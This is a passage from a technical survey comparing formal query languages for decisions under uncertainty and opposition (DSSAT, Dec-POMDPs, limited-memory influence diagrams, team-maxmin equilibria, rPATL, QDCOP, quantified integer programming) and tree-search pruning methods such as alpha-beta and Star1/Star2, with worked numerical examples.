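For example, if a₀ = a₁ = 0, Ben always wins when y = 0 and wins half the time when y = 1. This prefix lets Ben see Ann's entire policy, which is harmless because partners can agree on their policies in advance. A PFU query can therefore represent the two-bit game if the modeller replaces Ann's answer with her policy. But each bit removed doubles the number of variables, so removing thirty bits would require over a billion variables.

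Before splitting variables, the solver simplifies the formula. Cheng and Jiang show that one simplification for DQBF fails when chance is involved. In DQBF, if two partners' answers must always agree, each answer can use only the information that both partners have. In DSSAT, the partners may do better by risking disagreement. Suppose the first partner sees a bit that is 1 with probability 0.8, the second sees an independent bit that is 1 with probability 0.5, and they win if both bits and both answers are all equal. If they agree in advance to answer 1, they win with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If each repeats their own bit, they win whenever the bits agree, which has probability 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

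*Function synthesis for maximizing model counting* (2023) described Cheng and Jiang's program as the only available DSSAT solver. DQBF solvers are more advanced. In the 2026 competition that Peyrer and Pulina report, each solver had 900 seconds and 8 GB of memory per formula. The winner, P3, solved 169 of 320 formulas. It generates candidate functions, searches for a case in which they fail and uses that case to improve them. The organisers disqualified two solvers that contradicted verified answers, which suggests that even the yes-or-no problem is hard to program correctly.

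### Teams that act over time

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, describes a team that acts over several steps. At each step, every agent takes an action, and the team earns a reward that depends on the actions and on a hidden state. The state then changes at random, and each agent receives its own observation. Two rescuers searching a building without a radio face this kind of problem. Each agent's policy maps its own past observations to its next action, and the goal is to choose policies that maximise the team's expected total reward.

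*Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* translates these problems into DSSAT. Each action becomes a "there exists" variable whose list contains that agent's earlier observations. Hidden states appear on nobody's list. The rest of the translation has to turn a sum of rewards into the probability that a formula is true, which takes three steps:

1. **Rewards.** Shift and scale the rewards so that none is negative and they add up to 1. A random variable then picks a combination of state and actions with a probability equal to its scaled reward, and the formula is true only if the pick matches what happened. Higher rewards thus make the formula more likely to be true.
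2. **Adding up.** Toss a fair coin at each step to decide whether the process continues or stops, and count only the reward at the step where it stops. With two steps, "stop, stop" counts the first reward and "continue, stop" counts the second, while the other two results make the formula false. Both rewards have a weight of ¼, so the formula averages over the steps instead of adding them, which changes the total only by a constant factor.
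3. **Observations.** Draw each observation uniformly at random, then require it to match a second draw from the correct distribution. The variables on the agents' lists are then plain random variables, as DSSAT requires.

The resulting probability is much smaller than the policy's value, but by the same known factor for every policy, so the same policies are best. The formula grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the number of combinations of state, joint action and joint observation. This is polynomial in the size of the original description, because the tables of a Dec-POMDP already list these combinations. Dec-POMDPs with finitely many steps are NEXPTIME-complete, so one shouldn't expect an exact translation that takes much less computation.

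### Influence diagrams that forget

Decision analysts dropped the no-forgetting assumption for a more practical reason. Lauritzen and Nilsson's *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* introduced limited-memory influence diagrams (LIMIDs) in 2001. In a LIMID, the parents of a decision are exactly the things known when it is made, so earlier observations and decisions are not remembered automatically. A LIMID can represent a forgetful person or a team whose members cannot share everything they know. All the decisions share one utility, so the two-bit game is a LIMID with arrows from x to a and from y to b.

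In one example, a farmer raises pigs for four months. A pig is ill in the first month with probability 0.1. A vet tests it once a month, three times in all, and each time may give it an injection that costs 100 kroner. The test is positive for 80% of ill pigs and 10% of healthy ones. From one month to the next, a healthy pig falls ill with probability 0.2, or 0.1 after an injection. An ill pig stays ill with probability 0.9, or 0.5 after an injection. At the end, the farmer sells a healthy pig for 1,000 kroner and an ill one for 300.

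A farmer who keeps records knows all the earlier tests and injections, so the third decision needs a rule for 2⁵ = 32 situations. A farmer without records knows only the latest result and needs a rule for two. With these numbers, the best plan without records is to give no injection in the first month, then inject after a positive test in the second and third. It earns about 727 kroner on average, compared with about 729 for the best plan with records, so records are worth only about 2 kroner per pig. Each additional test or decision would double the number of situations that a farmer with records has to plan for.

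Lauritzen and Nilsson search for a plan by single policy updating. The method fixes all the policies except one, replaces that one with the best reply to the others, moves on to the next and stops when no single change helps. No round makes the plan worse, but the method may stop before it reaches the best plan. In the earlier game, where two partners do best if both go left, it can get stuck with both going right because neither partner can gain by changing alone. Starting from random policies usually gives better results.

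Short lists make LIMIDs easier than general DSSAT because the policies are short enough to write down. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, De Campos and Zaffalon, 2012) shows that finding the best plan is still NP-hard, even if the diagram has a simple, almost tree-like structure and each variable has a bounded number of values. The paper's exact algorithm nevertheless solved random problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ possible plans.

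### Why a team needs shared coins

With an opponent, a team may have to randomise, and it then matters whether its members can randomise together. von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied teams whose members cannot. For two partners with independent mixed strategies p and q, the team-maxmin value is

$$\max_{p,\,q} \; \min_z \; \sum_{a,b} p(a)\, q(b)\, u(a,b,z)$$

A team-maxmin equilibrium consists of strategies that achieve this value, together with a suitable reply by the opponent. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) point out in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* that, when a team faces one opponent, this is also the best Nash equilibrium for the team.

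Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, works out a version of matching pennies with three coins. Two partners and an opponent secretly turn their coins to heads or tails, and the team gets 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. If the partners show heads with probabilities p and q, the team's expected payoff is pq when the opponent shows heads and (1 − p)(1 − q) when the opponent shows tails, so the opponent picks the side with the lower payoff. If p + q is at most 1, then pq is at most p(1 − p), which is at most ¼. If p + q is more than 1, the same argument applies to (1 − p)(1 − q). The partners achieve ¼ by each showing heads with probability ½, so ¼ is the team-maxmin value.

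If the opponent instead commits first to a probability of showing heads, the partners can both show the more likely side and win at least half of the time. The opponent's best choice is a fair coin, which gives the team ½. So the order of max and min matters even with mixed strategies, and the minimax theorem fails. The theorem requires that a player can mix any two plans. The team's ideal mixture here would be "both heads" half of the time and "both tails" the other half, but partners who flip independent fair coins show different sides half of the time.

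The partners can fix this by tossing a coin in secret before the game and both showing the result, which guarantees ½. Farina describes the general method as choosing one of several sealed envelopes, each with a complete plan for every member of the team. The partners don't have to meet on the day, because they can use a common signal, such as the time on a clock, to generate the same random numbers. The best guarantee with such plans is called the team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation, and the minimax theorem holds for it.

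In the announcement game, Ann and Ben use a shared coin as a secret code. Ann announces the true bit if the coin lands heads and the opposite bit if it lands tails. Ben knows how the coin landed, so he always guesses correctly. The announcement tells Carl nothing, so he guesses wrong half of the time and the team wins with probability ½. Without the shared coin, Carl learns everything that Ben learns from the announcement, and Carminati and colleagues find that the team cannot do better than ¼.

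Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, distinguish three levels of communication. Applied to the games above, they give these probabilities of winning:

| What the partners can do | Two bits | Three coins | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on policies, but toss coins separately | ¾ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Also share a secret coin before play | ¾ | ½ | ½ |
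| Also talk privately during play | 1 | ½ | ½ |

Basilico and colleagues bound how much a team can lose without shared coins in games where everyone moves at once. With n players, including the opponent, and m actions each, the correlated value is at most mⁿ⁻² times the team-maxmin value, and some games reach this bound. The three-coin game has n = 3 and m = 2, so its ratio of 2 is the largest possible for a game of that size. With three partners and ten actions each, the ratio can be 100. In games with several moves, Celli and Gatti show that the loss can grow without limit as the game tree gets larger.

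The extended form of DSSAT, which adds "for all", can express some of this. For the three-coin game, the opponent's variable goes first, followed by a fair coin that appears on both partners' lists, and the value is ½. With two fair coins, one on each list, the value is ¼. But only "there exists" variables have lists. Carl hears the announcement but doesn't see the bit, and no position in the prefix gives him the first without the second.

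### Solving games between teams

A team that shares coins is equivalent to one forgetful player. Carminati and colleagues imagine a coordinator who decides for Ann, forgets what Ann saw, and then decides for Ben. Choosing a complete plan at random corresponds to partners sharing a coin, while tossing a separate coin at each decision corresponds to partners randomizing independently. Conversely, any forgetful player can be treated as a team by giving each decision situation to a different member. Results about teams therefore also apply to players with imperfect memory, as long as everyone knows how many moves have been made.

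For games between two such teams, Carminati and colleagues prove that finding the best guarantee without shared coins is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the class one level above SAT in the polynomial hierarchy. With shared coins, the problem is complete for Δ₂ᴾ, which contains the problems solvable in polynomial time with calls to a perfect SAT solver. Δ₂ᴾ is contained in Σ₂ᴾ, so sharing coins helps the team without making its problem harder. Both classes are far below NEXPTIME, but these results are not directly comparable with those for DSSAT, because they measure the input by the size of the whole game tree, and a DSSAT formula can describe a tree exponentially larger than itself.

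With shared coins, the problem is a linear program, but it has far too many variables, one for every joint plan. *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, An and Černý, 2020) uses column generation, which starts with a few plans, then repeatedly solves the game restricted to the current plans and adds the team's best joint reply to the opponent's current strategy. Finding that reply is the hard step, and the paper's faster way to find it made the method several orders of magnitude quicker than earlier ones on large games.

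Carminati and colleagues avoid listing the joint plans. Their coordinator knows only what the whole team knows and gives each member an instruction for every possible private observation. In poker, two colluding players would follow instructions such as "bet with a king, fold with a jack". When the first player bets, the coordinator can rule out the jack. These instructions use the same device as splitting Ann's answer into a₀ and a₁. The coordinator never forgets anything, so standard methods for two-player games with hidden information apply.

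The cost depends on how much the partners' information differs. If b is the largest number of options at any decision and k measures the difference in information, the size of the new representation is at most on the order of

$$(\text{nodes in the game tree}) \times (b+1)^{k+1}$$

With two options, the second factor is 81 for k = 3 and about 10 billion for k = 20. In experiments, the method was much faster than its competitors when k was low.

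All these methods assume that partners want the same thing. Zhang (2025), in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, allows partners to have different utilities while they coordinate against a common opponent, as countries with different interests might. Finding any co-opetition equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and finding the best one for the team is NP-hard. But for a broad class of zero-sum games that includes those with identical utilities, linear programming finds the best one in polynomial time.

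## Other query languages that mix the same operators

Several other fields have developed languages for asking what some agents can achieve while others resist. Computer scientists who verify network protocols and robots use rPATL, short for probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards. Researchers on distributed problem solving use quantified distributed constraint optimisation (QDCOP), and those in operations research use quantified integer programming (QIP). They differ from PFU queries, and from one another, in four respects:

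| Language | What the quantifiers apply to | What is optimised | Length of play | Simultaneous moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFU query | variables | expected utility | fixed by the prefix | no |
| rPATL | policies of a coalition and of everyone else | a probability or an expected reward | limited or unlimited | yes, in later versions |
| QDCOP | variables, one for each agent | total cost in the worst case | fixed by the prefix | no |
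| QIP | integer variables | linear cost in the worst case | fixed by the prefix | no |

XSSAT belongs in the first row, with a probability in place of expected utility.

### Naming a coalition

A turn-based stochastic game has finitely many states, each belonging to one player. That player picks an action when the game is in that state. The next state is then random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. All players see the current state, and play can go on forever.

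Chen, Forejt and colleagues, in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, introduced rPATL for these games. A typical formula is

$$\langle\langle C \rangle\rangle \; P_{\ge q}\,[\,F\ \text{goal}\,]$$

where C is a set of players, the coalition, and F means "eventually". The formula is true in a state if the members of C have policies that reach the goal with probability at least q, whatever policies the other players follow. For instance, one can ask whether nodes 1 and 2 of a network can make a protocol finish within 45 seconds with probability at least 0.95, whatever nodes 3 and 4 do.

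To evaluate the formula, one merges the members of C into a single player and everyone else into a second. Replacing the threshold with a question mark gives the best probability that C can secure:

$$\sup_{\sigma_C} \; \inf_{\sigma_{\text{others}}} \; \Pr(F\ \text{goal})$$

Here σ stands for a whole policy. The operators sup and inf replace max and min when the players may only be able to get arbitrarily close to the best value.

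The coalition's policy comes first in this expression, but the other players gain nothing from that order, because either C can secure a probability of at least q or the others can keep it below q. The value is therefore the same as if the players made their choices one at a time, as in a PFU query.

### A game without a time limit

Let v(s) be the best probability of reaching the goal that C can secure from state s. These values satisfy

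$$
v(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a goal state} \\ \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') & \text{if a member of } C \text{ moves at } s \\ \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') & \text{if anyone else moves at } s \end{cases}
$$

A state with only one action takes the average. Play can return to an earlier state, so v appears on both sides, and one cannot start at the last move and work backwards.

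For example, a messenger wants to get out of a besieged town. If she takes the bridge, she gets through with probability 0.5 and is otherwise captured. If she enters the forest, a guide chooses between two paths. The short path gets her through with probability 0.3, leads to capture with probability 0.1 and brings her back to the town with probability 0.6. For the long path, these probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Write t for the value in the town and f for the value in the forest. If the coalition consists of the messenger alone, the equations are

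$$t = \max(0.5,\; f), \qquad f = \min(0.3 + 0.6t,\;\; 0.2 + 0.7t)$$

If the guide belongs to the coalition too, the minimum becomes a maximum.

Value iteration starts with 1 for the goal and 0 for every other state, then applies the equations over and over. After k rounds, it gives the best probability of reaching the goal within k steps. From the town, the results are:

| Steps allowed | Messenger alone | Messenger and guide |
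|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 0.610 | 0.696 |
| 21 | 0.662 | 0.748 |
| No limit | 0.667 | 0.75 |

With one or two steps left, the messenger should take the bridge. With more, she should enter the forest, and with no step limit she should enter it whenever she is back in town. A hostile guide always picks the long path, so t = 0.2 + 0.7t, which gives t = ⅔. A friendly guide picks the short one, which gives t = ¾.

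Starting from 0 matters because the equations can have more than one solution. A captured messenger stays captured, so the equation for that state is v = v, which any number satisfies. The right value is the smallest solution, 0.

Knowing when to stop is harder. Chen and colleagues stop once the values change by less than a chosen threshold, but this doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. If a player wins with probability 0.0001 at each step and otherwise tries again, the true value is 1. A program with a threshold of 0.001 would stop after the first round, which changes the value by only 0.0001.

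### Three ways to count rewards

In rPATL, one can also ask for the expected reward that a coalition collects before it reaches a goal. If a play never reaches the goal, Chen and colleagues allow its reward to be infinite, zero or whatever the players have collected.

For example, a game show contestant can go home with the winnings or play another round. Each round adds €1,000 with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends the game, so that the contestant never reaches the goal of going home with the money. If contestants keep what they have collected even then, they should always play on, and they win €4,000 on average. If they get nothing, another round is worth playing only while 0.8 × (winnings + 1,000) exceeds the winnings, which means below €4,000. Stopping at €4,000 gives an expected reward of 0.8⁴ × 4,000 ≈ €1,638. This second version requires memory because the best policy depends on the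 amount collected so far. Memory is never needed in the first version or in a third, which counts the reward as infinite if the goal is never reached. The third version suits quantities to be minimised, such as the time until a task is finished.

### How hard the games are

Chen and colleagues show that checking most rPATL formulas is in both NP and coNP, so a yes or no answer has a short proof. Answering bounded PFU queries is PSPACE-complete, but the input can be much smaller, because a network can describe exponentially many states in a few small tables, whereas a stochastic game lists every state.

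When Chen and colleagues wrote, the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm for these games was a long-standing open problem. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (2026) gives one for games with a fixed number of random positions, and cites a quasipolynomial algorithm, with running times such as n^(log n), for the general turn-based case. In a mean-payoff game, players compete over the long-run average reward per step. Reaching a goal is a special case. If play stays at the goal forever once it gets there, with a reward of 1 at each step, and all other states give 0, the expected average is the probability of reaching the goal.

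An extended logic, rPATL*, covers goals such as visiting a charging station infinitely often. These lead to parity games, in which each state has a number and the winner depends on whether the most important number that keeps recurring is odd or even. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, 2025) gives a direct polynomial-time translation of stochastic parity games into games about reaching a goal.

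The main tool for rPATL is PRISM-games. Chen and colleagues used it to study an algorithm for sharing local electricity among neighbouring households. They found that households could have a strong incentive to deviate from the algorithm, and proposed changes to prevent this. Their largest model had seven households and over six million states, and the tool took about 21 minutes to build and check it.

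### Coalitions compared with prefixes

A PFU query can express an rPATL question with a step limit. For each step, the network needs a variable for the state and one for each player's action. The feasibility functions allow players only an "idle" action when it isn't their turn. For each step, the prefix repeats a maximum over the coalition's actions, a minimum over the other players' actions and a sum over the next state. But a prefix has finite length, so no single query covers the last row of the messenger's table.

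An rPATL operator fixes each player as either in the coalition or against it, while a query's prefix can treat each decision separately. Suppose the guide is loyal on the first trip but may betray the messenger later. A query can express this with a maximum for the guide's first choice and minimums for the later ones. To express it in rPATL, one has to change the game by adding a separate forest state for the first trip and splitting the guide into two players. The messenger and the loyal guide can then secure 0.3 + 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.7.

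Hidden facts are also easier to handle in a prefix than in a stochastic game. In the small treasure hunt, the positions of the treasure and the gangster come last in the prefix because John doesn't know them when he opens a door. If these positions were part of the state of a stochastic game, John would see them and win €10,000 every time instead of €4,400 on average. To avoid this, the modeller would have to let chance draw them after he opens the door, with probabilities that take into account what he heard.

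On the other hand, an rPATL formula can leave the coalition unspecified. If each player has a price, one can ask whether any coalition that costs at most a given amount can secure the goal. If hiring the guide costs €100 and the messenger works for free, a probability of 0.7 requires a budget of €100. With PFU queries, one would have to try each coalition in turn. The rPATL formula only shortens the notation, since Chen and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard.

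### Simultaneous moves and separate goals

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, extended rPATL to games in which players choose at the same time. In each round of value iteration, every state now requires the solution of a small matrix game:

$$v_k(s) = \text{value of the matrix } Z, \qquad z_{ij} = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_i, b_j)\; v_{k-1}(s')$$

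Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the two sides' possible actions, and the value is the one that mixed strategies guarantee. A linear program finds it.

One of their examples is rock-paper-scissors, repeated until somebody wins. A win is worth 1 to the first player, a loss 0 and a draw the value of the remaining rounds. Choosing each move with probability ⅓ is best, so

$$v_k = \tfrac13\,(1 + 0 + v_{k-1})$$

With one, two and three rounds, the first player can secure winning probabilities of 1/3, 4/9 and 13/27. The limit is ½.

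Kwiatkowska and colleagues also added formulas for two coalitions with separate goals. Evaluating such a formula means finding the largest sum of the two coalitions' results in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. For example, two users share a radio channel, and each has enough energy for one transmission. If both transmit at once, each succeeds only with probability q. If both just want to get a message through, one of them waits in the best equilibria, and both are certain to succeed. If both want to be among the first to transmit, they transmit immediately, so each succeeds with probability q.

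Choosing the equilibrium with the highest sum is optimistic. In another example, a player and a two-person coalition get 6 and 9 if everyone cooperates, but they get 2 and 4 in some other equilibria. The formula gives 15, even though players who distrust each other may end up with a total of 6.

Formulas can also be nested, so the relationship between players can change during play. In one example, two robots first work as a team to reach a suitable state with probability at least 0.75. From that state, they can pursue separate goals in equilibrium and need at most 5 steps in total on average. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) extends the logic to any number of coalitions. PRISM-games 3.0 supports turn-based, concurrent and timed games, according to the website of PRISM, the program it builds on.

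### Uncertain probabilities and partial observation

All these methods require exact probabilities, but probabilities are often estimated from limited data. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) allows intervals instead and assumes that "nature" picks the worst values within them. Suppose the long path's risk of capture lies between 0.05 and 0.15, and the chance of returning to town adjusts accordingly. Nature picks 0.15, so t = 0.2 + 0.65t, and the messenger's guarantee falls from 0.667 to 0.571. A PFU query could represent nature by minimizing over a decision variable that sets the risk to either 0.05 or 0.15 before each such trip. These two values are enough because the expected value changes linearly with the probability.

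When two players have opposed goals, nature chooses the probabilities that favour the second player, and He and Parker report that their program runs about as fast as it does with exact probabilities. When the players have separate goals, an equilibrium may not exist, because it has to hold for every probability in the interval. In the trust example, with a bonus of 2 and a probability of success between 0.4 and 0.8, helping is worth between −0.2 and 0.6 to B. Neither helping nor refusing is always best, so no subgame-perfect equilibrium holds across the whole interval.

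Hidden information is a bigger obstacle when play has no time limit. The finite team problems in the previous section were hard, but an algorithm can solve them by trying every policy. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a version of the logic without rewards in which policies can use only what the players observe. If these policies can also use unlimited memory, checking a formula is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The paper therefore also considers policies with limited memory.

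### Agents that compute the answer together

In a distributed constraint optimisation problem (DCOP), each agent controls one variable, and cost functions link pairs of agents. The agents exchange messages to find the values with the lowest total cost. The survey *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (2016) explains that the other models in this field assume full cooperation, while the quantified version, QDCOP, allows adversaries.

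*Distributed Search Methods for Quantified Distributed Constraint Optimization Problem* (Matsui, Silaghi and colleagues, 2013) puts a quantifier in front of each variable. Its functions are costs, so "there exists" becomes a minimum and "for all" a maximum, the reverse of the convention for utilities.

They mention power grids in which some consumers refuse to save energy. As a numerical example, let a power plant choose low or high output. An uncooperative household then decides how much to use, and a cooperative one adapts to both. After the second household has made its best choice, the total costs are:

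| Output | First household uses little | First household uses a lot | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| High | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The plant should choose high output, which limits the cost to 3. If everyone cooperated, low output would give a cost of 0. Matsui and colleagues treat 0 and 3 as lower and upper bounds on the optimal cost.

To compute the upper bound, the agents form a tree that respects the order of the quantifiers. Each agent sends its current value down the tree. It then adds its own costs to those that the agents below report, takes the minimum or maximum over its options and sends the result up. The adversaries also have to take part in this calculation. Since a real burglar would not exchange messages with the sensors, Matsui and colleagues suggest that a nearby sensor do his calculations for him.

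Any QDCOP is a PFU query in which all variables are decision variables and the local functions are costs. A PFU query can also include chance, such as a wind turbine that fails with probability 0.1, but QDCOP has no operator for chance. A PFU query defines the answer but not who computes it. QDCOP adds a record of which agent owns each variable and a method by which the agents find the answer without handing all their data to one computer.

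### Integer programs with an opponent

An integer program minimises a linear function over whole numbers that satisfy linear constraints. Quantified integer programming assigns some of the variables to an opponent. According to *A general model-and-run solver for multistage robust discrete linear optimization* (2022), Subramani introduced linear programs with "for all" variables in 2003 and the integer version in 2004, and Wolf and Lorenz later added an objective function to minimise.

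Quantified integer programming is mainly applied to planning in several stages when the probabilities are unknown. The planner alternates between making decisions and learning new information, and tries to minimize the worst-case cost. Each later decision is usually written as a function of everything learned before it. *Multistage Robust Discrete Optimization via Quantified Integer Programming* (2020) shows that a quantified program can leave these functions out, as a PFU query does.

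Hartisch and Chew (2025), in *An Expansion-Based Approach for Quantified Integer Programming*, give this example:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{x_1} \max_{x_2} \min_{x_3} \max_{x_4} \min_{x_5} \;\; & 2x_2 + x_4 + 2x_5 - x_1 - 3x_3 \\
\text{subject to} \quad & 2x_1 + x_3 \le 4 + x_5 \\
& x_1 + x_3 = 1 + x_2 + x_5 \\
& x_2 + x_3 \le 2 + x_4 + x_5 \\
& x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 \le 3
\end{aligned}
$$

The first variable can be 0, 1 or 2, and the others 0 or 1. The opponent must also satisfy x₂ + x₄ ≤ 1. These two variables could represent two machines, at most one of which will break down.

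If the planner starts with x₁ = 0, the opponent replies x₂ = 1. The second constraint then requires x₃ = 2 + x₅, which is impossible. If x₁ = 1, the planner can continue with x₃ = 1 and x₅ = 1 − x₂. The total cost is then x₄ − 2, which is at most −1. If x₁ = 2, the planner has to set x₃ = 0, and the cost can reach 1. So x₁ = 1 is best, and the value is −1. Without the opponent's constraint, both machines could break down, and then no plan would satisfy both the second and fourth constraints.

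The opponent's constraint works like a feasibility function in a PFU network, but in Hartisch and Chew's version it can contain only the opponent's variables. The card game from the section on networks doesn't fit this restriction, because player 2 is not allowed to copy player 1's card. PFU queries can also take averages, which QIP cannot do.

QIP is better suited than PFU to variables with large numeric ranges. Yasol, an open-source solver, accepts integer variables with ranges of up to 40 bits, or about a trillion values. It also accepts continuous variables in the last stage if that stage belongs to the planner. PFU variables have finitely many values, and a table with an entry for each of a trillion values would be impractical. A linear constraint describes the same relation with a few coefficients.

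QIP is as hard as QBF even when its variables can only be 0 or 1, because any clause can be written as a linear constraint. For example, "x or not y" becomes x + (1 − y) ≥ 1. In *An algorithmic framework for 0/1-QIP solvers*, Ederer, Lorenz and colleagues describe the problem as PSPACE-complete and compare it to chess.

Hartisch and Chew's program, EQuIPS, collects the opponent's strongest replies, whereas earlier QIP solvers search through the possible moves in the order of the prefix. EQuIPS begins by ignoring the opponent and proposing any first move, then looks for a reply that defeats it. If it finds one, it adds the reply to a list, and its next proposal must work against every reply on the list. In the example, x₁ = 0 fails against x₂ = 1, so the next proposal must be x₁ = 1 or x₁ = 2, and the opponent has no winning reply to either. To find the lowest cost, the program repeats this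 process with different cost limits. Here the planner can guarantee a cost of at most −1 but not of at most −2.

This approach works best when the prefix switches between the two players only a few times, because each reply on the list adds its own copy of the later variables. In Hartisch and Chew's experiments, EQuIPS outperformed the search-based solvers on some problems. On some problems that can also be written as QBFs, linear constraints made it considerably faster than QBF solvers of the same type.

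## Searching the tree and skipping branches

The recursive evaluation from the section on complexity works for any PFU query. Pralet and colleagues write it as a search procedure. In simplified form:

```
Answer(prefix, A)
    if the prefix is empty
        return the combined value of all local functions at A
    x  ← leftmost variable of the prefix
    op ← operator of x
    result ← ◊
    for each value a of x
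        result ← op(result, Answer(prefix without x, A plus x = a))
    return result
```

A contains the values chosen so far and starts empty. The result starts as ◊ because every elimination operator ignores that value. If the query has free variables, the procedure runs once for each combination of their values.

With n variables of at most d values each and m local functions, the running time is at most on the order of m · n · ln(d) · dⁿ. The factor dⁿ is the number of leaves, and n · ln(d) accounts for looking up an entry in a table. Twenty variables with three values each give about 3.5 billion leaves. Memory is much less of a problem because it grows only linearly with the size of the input.

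Most improvements skip parts of the tree that cannot change the answer. The simplest is to check each local function as soon as all its variables have values. For example, when Peter orders before the guests arrive, the search can skip all 16 leaves below fish with red wine, because that menu breaks the restaurant's rule.

### Cuts between a maximum and a minimum

Alpha-beta pruning skips options that a player would never choose. In the earlier card game, player 1 gets a point for each card that beats player 2's reply. Suppose the search has found that opening with the king guarantees 2 points. It then tries the queen and finds that player 1 gets 2 points if player 2 replies with the jack. Since player 2 picks the reply with the lowest value, the queen is worth at most 2 and can't improve on the king. The search therefore skips player 2's other reply. Opening with the jack yields only 1 point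 against the first permitted reply, so the search skips the second reply too.

The search examines four of the six permitted replies. It would have examined all six if it had tried both the openings and the replies in the order jack, queen, king. Good guesses about which moves are strong therefore save work but don't change the answer.

In a longer prefix, the search passes two numbers down the tree. Alpha is the highest value the maximising player can already guarantee through another choice, and beta is the lowest value the minimising player can already hold the result to. The search leaves a node once it has established that the node's value is at most alpha or at least beta. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) cites a 1975 result by Knuth and Moore that alpha-beta search may visit only about the square root of the number of nodes, which in the best case means about a thousand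 nodes in a tree of a million.

### Bounds at chance nodes

One bad outcome is enough to rule out a choice when an opponent picks the outcome, but not when chance does, because the other outcomes may make up for it. The search needs an upper bound on the value of those other outcomes before it can skip any branches at a chance node.

Suppose the values are probabilities of winning and the maximising player already has an option worth 0.6. Another option leads to a fair coin toss, and the search finds that heads is worth 0.1. Even if tails were worth 1, the average would be 0.55, so the search drops the option without looking at tails. *Integrating Planning and Execution in Stochastic Domains* (2013) calls this utility pruning. It also describes more aggressive pruning for searches that estimate the value of a position instead of playing it out. If the estimates for an option average 0.3 and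 can be wrong by at most 0.1, the option is worth at most 0.4, so the search can drop it without looking deeper.

In 1983, Ballard worked out how to combine such bounds with alpha-beta. In one of his examples, a chance node has four equally likely outcomes with values between 0 and 10. If the first two are worth 5 and 3, the node is worth at least (5 + 3 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2 and at most (5 + 3 + 10 + 10)/4 = 7. The search can skip the other two outcomes if alpha is at least 7 or beta is at most 2.

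The same bounds also give a new alpha for each outcome. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i and uⱼ the highest value that outcome j could still have. Then

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\alpha - \sum_{j \neq i} p_j u_j}{p_i}$$

If outcome i is worth at most αᵢ, the whole node is worth at most alpha. In the coin example, αᵢ for heads is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.2, so the search can stop exploring heads as soon as it finds that heads is worth at most 0.2.

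*Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (Lanctot, Saffidine and colleagues, 2013) describes two of Ballard's algorithms, Star1 and Star2. Star1 uses the bounds above. Star2 first searches only one move after each outcome, which may be enough for a cut.

The trader from the opening section shows the difference. The square is worth 4.6, and no profit at the beach exceeds 11. Star1 looks at both of the rival's positions in dry weather and finds that the beach is worth 7. To beat the square, the beach would have to be worth more than (4.6 − 0.6 × 7)/0.4 = 1 in wet weather. A nearby rival reduces the wet-weather profit to −4, so the search stops after three of the four leaves. Star2 first looks at a nearby rival in both kinds of weather. The rival can always choose to be nearby, so the beach is worth at most 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × (−4) = 2.6, and the search stops after two leaves. If Star2 had looked at a distant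 rival first, the bound would have been 6.6, which is too high to rule out the beach.

Hauk, Buro and Schaeffer found in *\*-Minimax Performance in Backgammon* that Star2 made full backgammon searches to depth 5 possible under tournament conditions, where the previous limit was 3. They also found that programs with good position estimates don't need deep searches to move their checkers well.

### Sampling the outcomes

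Pruning doesn't help much when each chance node has many outcomes, because the bounds stay wide until the search has examined most of them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore draw c outcomes at random and average their values. They prove that the error is probably small if c is large enough, however many outcomes there are. But with values between −1 and 1, ten moves per position and a search two moves deep, their guarantee requires over 5,000 samples at each chance node to be 95% sure of an error of at most 0.2. In their experiments, between 1 and 30 samples worked best.

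With 0.2 seconds per search, the sampling versions beat the corresponding full searches in all four games tested. In Can't Stop, a dice game, Star2 with sampling won 85% of its games against ordinary Star2. Pruning helped less consistently. In one game, sampling alone did slightly better than sampling with Star1, because tracking the bounds took more time than the cuts saved.

Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026), in *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information Games*, also sample chance outcomes but keep the exact probabilities. On each pass through the tree, their program follows the best move found so far for whichever player is to move, draws one outcome at each chance node and adds a new position. A neural network estimates the new position's value, and the program updates the maxima, minima and averages above it. Once the program has found a move's exact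 value, it doesn't revisit that move.

They tested this method on eight games with 10 seconds per move, playing 1,800 matches per game against expectiminimax. On a scale from −100 (losing every match) to 100 (winning every match), it averaged 6.8. Ordinary expectiminimax scored −1.0, and the best version of Monte Carlo tree search, a widely used sampling method, scored −6.8. The advantage is small and varies by game. In the board game Azul, for example, Monte Carlo tree search did better than the standard version of the new method.

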